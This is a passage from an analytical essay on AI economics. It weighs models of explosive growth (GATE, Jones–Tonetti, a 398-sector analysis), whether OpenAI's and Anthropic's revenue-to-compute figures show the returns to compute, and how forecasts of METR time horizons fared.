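- **Output pays for the next round.** An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment so as to maximise people's welfare over time.

The labour input uses the same type of formula that the AI Futures Project uses for coding tasks, with ρ set to −0.65, so tasks are complements. In an Epoch AI example with ρ at −0.5 and no movement of workers between tasks, unlimited AI labour for a third of tasks would raise the total labour input only 2.25-fold.

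Several parameters determine the returns to compute. In Epoch AI's experience, the most influential are the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. Users can set the compute needed for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The default returns to research are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software.

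### How sensitive are its results?

Epoch AI's announcement of its model, *GATE* (2025), reports economic growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation proceeds. Epoch AI said it planned a full sensitivity analysis. The nearest equivalent is *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), which varies the obstacles to growth. On the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them. Making tasks much stronger complements usually didn't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years.

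They then added three more obstacles at once. Investors undervalued the benefits of research by a factor of ten, investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lost their tasks could not move to others. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and exceeded 30% around full automation.

The result is less robust than it may appear, because these tests don't vary the parameters that Epoch AI considers most influential. The doubts about automation also affect only what investors believe, and AI still automates every task in the simulation.

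GATE also fits present behaviour badly. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates companies spent on compute in 2024. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They also consider its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends using the model only for qualitative patterns.

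GATE's simplifications bias its growth estimates in both directions. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, which understates growth, and it assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots, which overstates it. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was most concerned that ρ never changes. AI that now assists experienced workers may later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this relationship changed. He also questioned the idea that an economy accumulates AI workers. In his view, it accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment, which run AI workers on demand. A forecaster then has to ask what limits the supply of that equipment.

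### The case for explosive growth

GATE builds on an argument that Tom Davidson set out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed in 2023. They define explosive growth as world output rising 30% a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years.

Unlike the AK model, this argument includes research, so output can rise faster than inputs. When AI can do all the work, more output pays for more machines and AI workers, and some of those workers do research that makes the economy more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%. If research effort grows in line with other inputs, output is proportional to those inputs raised to the power α + 0.32, where α is now the combined elasticity of output to everything the economy can build. Returns are increasing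 whenever α exceeds 0.68.

This allows for some inputs that nobody can build, such as land. If those inputs had an elasticity of 0.2, α would be 0.8, and multiplying all other inputs by ten would raise output about 13-fold. Without the gains from research, output would rise only 6.3-fold.

Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu present explosive growth as plausible but not certain. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that high confidence in it is unwarranted, citing open questions including regulation and physical bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho similarly argue that GATE should make people doubt anyone who is sure that explosive growth will happen or sure that it won't.

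### Hammond's objections

Samuel Hammond, an economist writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, 2023), considers these models useful thought experiments but limited for forecasting. He expects AI to accelerate growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

One of his objections is that the AK model produces steady growth only if α is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth from accumulating capital eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. This matters a great deal in the very long run but much less for a forecast of the next few decades. With α at 0.95, ten successive doublings of capital would still raise output 724-fold, compared with 1,024-fold at exactly 1.

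A more damaging objection is that the gains from research may shrink. Hammond expects the estimate of 0.32 to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because it describes research at its present scale. If it did, any input the economy can't expand would bring back diminishing returns.

He also argues that returns in one industry don't carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and new ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. A model with one stock of capital and one level of productivity can't represent this. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever remains expensive to produce, so the slowest-improving industries increasingly determine overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

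GATE's complementary tasks produce a version of the Baumol effect, so that part of the criticism applies more to the plain AK model. Hammond's point about demand is harder to answer with GATE because it has only one consumer good.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the criticism about scarce inputs a precise form. In their model, output depends on a large number of tasks:

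Y = Z · [∫ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, aᵢ is the task's importance, Z is general productivity and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Either capital or labour can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which makes tasks complements. If all tasks are equally important, the formula then reduces to

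Y = Z / (average of 1/Yᵢ).

A task that machines do in unlimited quantity contributes nothing to the average, but output stays finite as long as other tasks are scarce. If machines do half the tasks and people do the other half, even infinitely productive machines only double output. This is the same ceiling as for research with fixed compute and a σ of 0.5. Extrapolating from the return on the first few improvements would badly overestimate the return on later ones.

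Automating more tasks raises the maximum output. The table shows this maximum, assuming unlimited machine work on the automated tasks, relative to output in an economy where people do everything.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers keep their old tasks | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

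Jones and Tonetti find that this pattern fits US history. The productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Yet if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would have disappeared. The falling income share of computers is another sign of complementarity. It dropped from about 4.3% of income in the private business sector around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if the price of computing fell faster than its use grew. However, the data mostly precede the recent surge in spending on AI chips.

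In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They describe the work as very preliminary, mainly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated.

### How quickly can AI remove the weak links?

One reply is that today's weak links can be automated in turn. Jones and Tonetti allow for this. On one of their three paths, automation continues until income becomes infinite in finite time. On another, a few tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The paths look very similar for the first 75 years, so whether the last task is ever automated has little effect on their near-term forecast.

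GATE reaches the opposite conclusion about the near term, although it assumes almost the same degree of complementarity. Its ρ of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 0.5. The two models differ mainly in the speed of automation.

Suppose the share of automated tasks rises from 10% to 30%, AI labour on those tasks is unlimited, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. In GATE's production function, with ordinary capital fixed, output rises by about 51%. Jones and Tonetti's historical figures imply that firms automated roughly 1.2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the change would take 21 years and raise output by about 2% a year, compared with about 23% a year if it took two years. Weak links limit how much output rises from automating a given set of tasks, but output can still grow very fast if that set expands quickly.

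Neither model has good evidence for how fast automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti rely on a long record, but mostly of machines that could not write software or do mathematics. In GATE, the speed of automation depends on a compute requirement taken from Cotra's biological anchors. AI's rapid progress on software tasks is a reason to expect automation to go faster than its historical average, but it is weak evidence about tasks that need physical work, legal authority or personal trust.

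The other reply is that if a task needs more robots or compute, the economy can make more, using factories that robots can also build. How fast that could happen depends on what each industry needs from the others, which a model with one capital stock leaves out.

### Growth rates from 398 sectors

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces the single ratio of output to capital with separate ratios for 398 sectors of the US economy. The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they are. For an economy with one product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

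g = (1 − m − d) / b.

For each dollar of output, m is the value of materials used up and d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year is b. If m were 0.5, d 0.1 and b 0.8, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.5 a year by reinvesting everything left over.

With many sectors, the three numbers become tables that record how much each sector needs from every other:

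(I − M − D) x = g · B · x,

where x lists the output of each sector and I is the identity matrix. The solution gives the highest growth rate that all sectors can sustain together and the mix of industries that achieves it. A sector that needs a lot of capital slows the sectors that buy from it, so the calculation picks up some of the scarcities that an aggregate hides.

The table shows how the time needed to double output changes with each added obstacle. "Emergency use" means running plants around the clock, with realistic maintenance.

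| Obstacles included so far | Doubling time, current plant use | Doubling time, emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing capital | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

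Robots and compute make little difference to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. The analysis assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, and that one server replaces more than a hundred people. If both robots and compute cost ten times as much, doubling would take 2.1 years at current plant use, before accounting for the other obstacles.

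Energy is a larger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Using solar or nuclear power instead of fossil fuels lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 a year to between 0.45 and 0.50, before accounting for construction delays.

Averaging across industries can either overstate or understate growth. The calculation gives the United States a growth rate of 0.54 a year with 45 sectors and 0.61 with 398. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes the gap to averaging, which hides industries that can expand quickly as well as those that can't.

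The sector estimates still use fixed ratios of inputs to output, so within each sector, doubling capital and materials always doubles output, as in the AK model. The analysis adjusts separately for worsening mines and scarcer fuel, but other scarce inputs, such as suitable land, are included only through their past costs.

The model is also less detailed than its 398 sectors suggest, because each sector takes its ratio of capital to output from one of about 70 broader industries. It therefore treats a leading-edge chip factory as no more capital-intensive than electronics manufacturing in general. The model assumes an average delay of six months for structures. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, which means an average delay of a little over two years because builders commit the capital gradually. Applying a two-year delay to all structures would still leave a growth rate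 of 0.46 to 0.49 a year at emergency use, before accounting for mining, energy and consumption. Chip factories could hold back compute for longer than this without stopping rapid growth in other industries.

The present economy is also far from the mix the calculation requires. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The shift would take several years even with full automation.

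These models depend on the assumption that all work is automated. If people still had to do some essential tasks, capital would again run into the limit that Jones and Tonetti describe, however quickly factories could copy themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are implicitly predicting that AI won't automate all work.

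## Can a steady ratio of revenue to compute hide diminishing returns?

In January 2026, OpenAI published figures in which revenue rises in proportion to computing capacity, much as output rises in proportion to capital in the AK model. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by chief financial officer Sarah Friar (2026), gives capacity in gigawatts of electrical power and revenue as an annual rate.

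| Year | Capacity | Annual revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. OpenAI was raising money at the time, so it had a reason to present compute as a safe investment.

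The table shows that revenue and compute grew together, but it doesn't show the return to compute, which is how much more revenue OpenAI would have earned from extra compute with the same models, products and customers.

### Two elasticities that fit the same figures

Suppose revenue follows

R = B · C^ε,

where C is compute, ε is the elasticity of revenue to compute, and B stands for everything else that affects revenue, such as better models and new products. Compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. An elasticity of 1 fits this if B stayed constant. An elasticity of 0.5 fits equally well if B grew 1.73-fold a year, because tripling compute then contributes another factor of 1.73.

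| | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth from other causes | None | 1.73-fold |
| Yearly revenue growth if compute triples | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effect on revenue of doubling compute alone | 2-fold | 1.41-fold |
| Yearly revenue growth if compute grows 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |

If the true elasticity is 0.5, assuming a value of 1 can cause errors in either direction. An investor will overestimate what an extra data centre would earn, while a forecaster will underestimate revenue growth when compute growth slows, because the other causes of growth would continue.

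If those other causes also depend on compute, as algorithmic progress partly does, a compute slowdown would slow B as well, and the forecaster's error would be smaller.

The published ratio is an average, but the investor needs the marginal return, which is the revenue from one more gigawatt. Under the formula above, the marginal return equals the average multiplied by the elasticity, so in 2025 it would have been about $10.5 billion a year at an elasticity of 1 and $5.3 billion at 0.5.

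That difference can determine whether an investment is profitable. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) cite estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $10 billion to $40 billion. They assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return. A gigawatt that cost $20 billion would then have to earn $8 billion a year, not counting the costs of electricity and staff. It could earn that much at an elasticity of 1 but not at 0.5. In a later post, *The work now within reach*, Friar says that OpenAI judges each investment by the demand it can serve and whether the returns justify the capital. That is the right test, but the average ratio of revenue to compute doesn't show whether a new investment passes it.

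Causation also runs from revenue to compute. Friar describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute, and says that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. If a company always spends 80% of its revenue on renting capacity, at $8 billion per gigawatt a year, its revenue will be $10 billion per gigawatt every year, however little the last gigawatt adds.

Unplanned changes in capacity would be better evidence. Friar says that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes lags behind it. If OpenAI published monthly figures, outsiders could check whether revenue jumped when a delayed data centre opened. Even then, the return to compute would probably look high during shortages and close to zero when chips were idle.

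### The ratio is steady only in gigawatts

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Revenue grew about tenfold, so revenue per unit of computing fell by about 40%. Fitting the same formula to these numbers with B held constant gives an elasticity of about 0.8 instead of 1.

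Inference also rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. If power was split the same way, revenue per gigawatt of inference capacity fell from about $38 billion to $21 billion. The calculation is rough, and the fall could reflect lower prices, more free users or longer reasoning as well as diminishing returns. But revenue per gigawatt of inference capacity can fall sharply while the overall ratio of revenue to compute stays steady.

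### Tenfold revenue from threefold compute

Anthropic's figures, by contrast, suggest increasing returns. Its revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year, while compute at leading developers has grown about threefold. With B held constant, the fitted elasticity is 2.1 (log 10 ÷ log 3). Taken literally, doubling Anthropic's compute would more than quadruple its revenue. If the company's compute grew fourfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of its spending, the elasticity would still be 1.7.

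A simple breakdown of revenue suggests a different explanation:

revenue = C · s · p / (1 − m).

Here s is the share of compute that serves customers, p is the cost of a unit of compute, and m is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for that compute. Revenue per unit of compute rises if any of the three rises, and all of them seem to have done so:

- Anthropic's margin was about 40% in 2025 and is probably above 80% on its Fable model. If that change applied to all sales, it would triple revenue per unit of compute.
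- Short-term rental prices for AI chips have risen more than 40% from their low in February 2026.
- Developers have been using more of their compute for customers, as OpenAI's figures show.

The higher margin and a threefold increase in compute would together raise revenue ninefold, so the other two changes would account for little of the growth. A second year like this would be harder because, with the share and cost of compute unchanged, another tenfold rise in revenue from a threefold increase in compute would require a margin of 94%.

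Some of the growth may reflect real economies of scale, because a developer pays for training once and can sell the model to any number of customers. But Anthropic could earn higher margins mainly because its models had improved relative to the alternatives. An elasticity of 2.1 attributes all of that improvement to compute, as an elasticity of 1 does for OpenAI.

### Why a good fit proves little

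Economists have argued about a similar problem since Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted their production function to US data in 1928. For the economy as a whole, output measured in money equals wages plus profits by definition:

Y = wL + rK,

where w is the average wage, L the number of workers, r the profit rate and K the value of capital. Felipe and McCombie (2020), in *The Illusions of Calculating Total Factor Productivity and Testing Growth Models*, show what follows if wages take a constant share a of output. The identity then becomes

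Y = A₀ · w^a · r^(1−a) · L^a · K^(1−a),

where A₀ is a constant. If the wage and profit terms together grow at a steady rate λ, this becomes

Y = A₀ · e^(λt) · L^a · K^(1−a).

The result is a Cobb–Douglas function with steady technical progress, but deriving it requires no assumptions about technology. A regression on such data will fit almost perfectly, and its estimated elasticities will equal the shares of wages and profits.

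For example, suppose wages take 70% of output and the profit rate stays constant. If employment grows 1% a year, capital 3% and the average wage 2%, output must grow 3%. A standard calculation attributes 0.7 points of that growth to labour, 0.9 to capital and the remaining 1.4 to productivity, but the 1.4 is just 70% of the 2% growth in the average wage.

Felipe and McCombie reran the original 1928 regression and got an elasticity of 0.23 for capital, close to its share of income. When they added a steady time trend to represent technical progress, the elasticity fell to −0.53. They then replaced the trend with a combination of sine and cosine waves. They chose these waves by trial and error to follow the movements of the wage and profit terms, not to describe how American factories worked. The fit became nearly perfect, with elasticities of 0.73 for labour and 0.27 for capital.

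Simulations in which the researcher knows the true technology support the argument. In 1971 the economist Franklin Fisher simulated economies in which no valid aggregate production function existed. A Cobb–Douglas function still fitted well whenever labour's share of income was roughly constant. In *The Estimation of Production Functions with Monetary Values* (2024), Felipe, Mehta and McCombie generated data from a known production function in physical units and converted them to money. Regressions on the money values gave estimates closer to the income shares than to the true elasticities. The estimates also converged on the shares when they generated the data without any physical production function.

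Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, agrees that the problem is real and deserves more attention, but says that Felipe and McCombie have sometimes exaggerated its scope. Temple also suggested that their criticism depends on special assumptions, which they denied in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*.

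Felipe and McCombie are right that a good fit on such data is no evidence for the technology. But the true elasticities may still equal the income shares, as standard theory predicts for competitive markets with constant returns to scale. The criticism means that a good fit can't be used to test that theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

This matters for estimates of research effort that set the elasticity to compute equal to compute's share of spending. Regressing AI companies' value added on their staff and the value of their compute may not be a reliable check on these estimates, because the regression could produce the spending shares even if the true elasticities were quite different. Experiments that relate FLOP to time horizon within one family of models avoid this problem, because no accounting rule connects the two.

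Even without the identity, revenue is a flawed measure of output because it combines the amount a company produces with the price it can charge, which depends on demand and competition. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) warns that using revenue in place of physical output is likely to bias estimates of the production function. For example, Anthropic's rising margin raises revenue without any increase in tokens sold.

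### Adding up different chips

Compute is a mixture of different things. In the 1950s the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson asked what unit could measure a nation's capital, since it consists of unlike machines. Adding up their money values makes the total depend on prices and the profit rate, which a theory that uses the total is supposed to explain. Measuring AI chips by their money value also makes the total depend on prices. When rents rise by 40%, a fixed stock of chips becomes more valuable without doing any more computing.

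Physical units avoid this but work only under strict conditions. *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) reviews these conditions, which economists worked out from the 1940s onwards. Economists can combine two kinds of equipment into one quantity only if the rate at which one can replace the other does not depend on how much labour works with them. They can combine firms with different equipment only if the firms' production functions are identical apart from a multiplier for the efficiency of their capital.

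Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. This is valid if a newer chip replaces the same number of H100s in every use, but chips differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, which matters more for some tasks than for others. Friar says that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. A total in gigawatts or FLOP adds the two together as if they were interchangeable.

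Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, show how much the choice of unit matters. They estimate that US spending on AI compute, valued at rental prices, grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while physical compute in H100-equivalents grew about 3.1-fold. They also adjust the output of inference for quality, using the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance. After they allow for longer answers, that price falls 94% a year, and quality-adjusted output grows about 39-fold.

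*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much slower fall of 38.5% a year, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 14% to 56%. It divides the launch price of each of 19 leading models by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The size of this adjustment is partly arbitrary because the index has an arbitrary zero.

The next table divides the logarithm of output growth by the logarithm of growth in physical compute, as if compute were the only cause.

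| Measure of US inference output | Yearly growth | Apparent elasticity to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in dollars | 2.4-fold | 0.8 |
| Adjusted with Bontadini and colleagues' price index | 4-fold | 1.2 |
| Adjusted by Korinek and McKelvey | 39-fold | 3.2 |

Returns look diminishing in the first row and strongly increasing in the last, although the chips are the same. None of the three numbers is the return to compute alone, because the adjusted output includes the gains from better algorithms.

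Korinek and McKelvey can't settle the question with their revenue figures either, because they assume a steady ratio of revenue to compute spending. Data on margins are scarce, so they set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times spending on inference compute in every year. This implies a constant margin of 33%, which would be badly wrong for a company whose margin doubled.

National accounts add a further problem because they assign capital to the company that owns it, even when another company uses it. A bank that rents AI through the cloud is recorded as buying a service, while the chips count as the provider's capital. Bontadini and colleagues point out that this understates the AI capital used by customers and overstates the return to capital among AI producers. A regression across industries would then compare the bank's output with a capital stock that leaves out most of the AI it uses.

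### What investment implies about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter start from spending and ask how productive AI would have to be for that spending to pay. They use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. They expect it to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Output in their AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α,

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is one-third. The assumed elasticity of output to capital is therefore one-third, so returns to capital diminish strongly when productivity is fixed.

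Companies in the model invest until the last dollar earns exactly the return investors require. Under this formula, the amount of capital they want is proportional to z. If 25% of capital wears out each year and the 2022 spending only replaced what wore out, the original stock was $620 billion. Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor x and companies expand their capital by the same factor. Over four years they must pay for the expansion and for replacing worn-out equipment, so

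620 × (x − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75x) = 2,452.

The solution is x = 2.7. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the spending makes sense only if companies believe AI productivity has risen by about that factor.

Once capital has caught up, output is also 2.7 times as high, so output per unit of capital is the same as before. In the model, the extra capital alone would have raised output only 1.39-fold, and the jump in productivity accounts for the other factor of 1.93. An observer who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that adding capital raises output proportionally.

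The estimate of 2.7 for x doesn't depend on α. If α were two-thirds, capital would account for a factor of 1.93 and productivity for a factor of 1.39, but their product would be the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on the required return, as long as that return stayed constant. Investment data can therefore suggest how much output companies expect, but not the return to capital.

The estimate measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. They also note that companies in a race may each invest as if they will win, which would make total spending too high. On the other hand, some of the 2022 spending went on things like Amazon's warehouses, so the original stock of AI capital may have been smaller than $620 billion, which would make the implied jump in productivity larger.

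The result also relies heavily on $1,090 billion of spending in 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. If the calculation stopped at the end of 2026, the implied factor would be about 2.0. Wachter and Wachter's forecasts for the whole economy are even more speculative. They range from 5 extra percentage points of US growth by 2030, with no further jump in productivity, to 58 points with two further jumps. The 50% yearly chance of each further jump is an assumption.

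### When a fixed ratio is good enough

Economists often defend aggregate production functions on practical grounds. Robert Solow, who made them a standard tool in the 1950s, wrote in 1966 that he had never considered the concept rigorously justifiable. He saw it as a parable or a device for handling data, to be used as long as it gave good results. In 1977 Fisher, Solow and James Kearl concluded from further simulations that such functions were too useful to give up but required care.

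The economist M. Ishaq Nadiri wrote in 1970 that aggregate production functions work mainly because aggregate data move within a narrow range. If capital, labour and methods keep growing in roughly the same proportions, a forecaster can get total output right without knowing what each contributes.

*The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, by Baqaee and Farhi, offers a more theoretical defence. It treats an aggregate production function as a summary of the interactions among many different producers, and gives formulas for deriving its elasticities from data on those producers. This answers the objection that such functions can have no foundation, but the formulas require detailed data that a ratio of revenue to gigawatts leaves out.

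OpenAI's ratio has done well by the practical standard. Applying the 2023 ratio to later capacity would have given revenue forecasts of $6 billion for 2024 and $19 billion for 2025. However, the mix of inputs was already changing, as chips became more efficient and a larger share of compute went to customers. The ratio stayed level because these and other changes happened to offset one another, which is a weaker basis for a forecast than a stable mix would be.

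If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, in line with its plans, the usual ratio of $10 billion per gigawatt would imply revenue of about $120 billion a year. An elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of 0.5 would imply about $150 billion if other causes kept raising revenue 1.73-fold a year, but only $50 billion if they stopped. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was aiming for revenue of $145 billion by 2029. If the company has more than 14.5 gigawatts by then, meeting that target would mean earning less than $10 billion per gigawatt.

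## How have the assumptions fared against later results?

A forecast can come true for the wrong reasons. One that assumed a fixed ratio of revenue to gigawatts, for example, would have done so for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Learning about returns to compute from a forecast requires a dated prediction, the amount of compute developers later used, and an unchanged measure of capability. Few published forecasts have all three.

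### What a fair test needs

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold in a year and time horizon to grow in proportion. If time horizon instead grows eightfold, the forecast was too low, but the reason depends on how much compute grew.

| Actual growth of compute | Implied exponent (forecast: 1) | What the forecaster got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.5 | Return too low |
| 8-fold | 1 | Compute too low |
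| 16-fold | 0.75 | Compute too low, return too high |

Outsiders seldom know which row applies, because developers rarely publish the training compute of their latest models. Even if outsiders knew the compute, the exponent would reflect better methods as well as more compute, unless someone held the methods fixed.

Measured time horizons can also change when the benchmark does. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks to its time-horizon benchmark and removed flawed ones. The 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, was 2 hours 53 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 57 minutes on the new ones, an increase of almost half a doubling with no change in the model. The problem is probably getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities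 are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November.

### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to time horizon against release date for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On that curve, growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025.

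They also proposed a model with two technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d the release date, b the quality of the base model and r the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. Both b and r follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. A product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology improves quickly as the previous one levels off. The product flattens once the final technology has matured. In the fitted model, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, so further rapid growth would need another breakthrough.

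Ge and colleagues compared the curves by calculating how far each one was from the data it had been fitted to. The last column shows the square root of the result, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
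| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve implied a low ceiling of at most about 6.4 hours, and probably a good deal less. This limit follows because a curve of this type is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the total error was too small for the curve to have missed any one model by more than about 20 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, had a time horizon of 12 hours. METR measured it on the new tasks, which had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by 37%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives only 8.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came just after the paper's data ended, had already exceeded the S-curve in METR's older results. It reached 4 hours 49 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported, while the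 S-curve allowed at most about 3.3 hours for a model of that date.

METR's seven-month doubling was too slow as well. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result on the new tasks, it would have put the time horizon at about 5.3 hours in February 2026. Single results are noisy, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month as Opus 4.6, reached 6.5 hours. METR thought the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably that high because it had too few long tasks.

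### Why the better fit made a worse forecast

The comparison favoured the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared error in minutes, the same measure used in the table, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of time horizon. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. Predicting one minute for a model with a six-second horizon is wrong by a factor of ten but adds less than one square minute to the total, while a 20-minute miss on a model with a three-hour horizon adds 400. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, compared with two for the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous.

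A more basic difficulty is that the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. The curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to how far it has risen toward the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling the gap is 10%, far smaller than the error in METR's estimates. By the time the gap is large enough to see, growth has slowed a lot, and a forecaster who finds a ceiling earlier has mostly fitted noise in the last few points. Leaving out the most recent models and predicting them from the others would have been a better check than error on the full data set, though 15 models is a small sample to split.

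Ge and colleagues said that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. That claim has held up better than their curve. Even so, the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of plateaus predicted too early, ahead of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off. The post accepts that every exponential must end but argues that anyone predicting when should model the process behind it. Without such a model, it argues, the default assumption should be that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, which gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years.

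That default leaves out what forecasters know about how long the money, chips and power for AI can keep growing. Release date is the only input that varies over time in either of Ge and colleagues' models. The models' failure is therefore evidence against using the shape of a curve to date a plateau, but it provides little evidence about returns to compute.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. In early results on METR's new tasks, however, the 80% time horizon rose from 41 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview about five months later, which is faster than tenfold a year. The slowdown could still come by the end of 2027, and testing the reasoning behind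 it would require data on the share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's progress doubles

The most direct evidence on what drives capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

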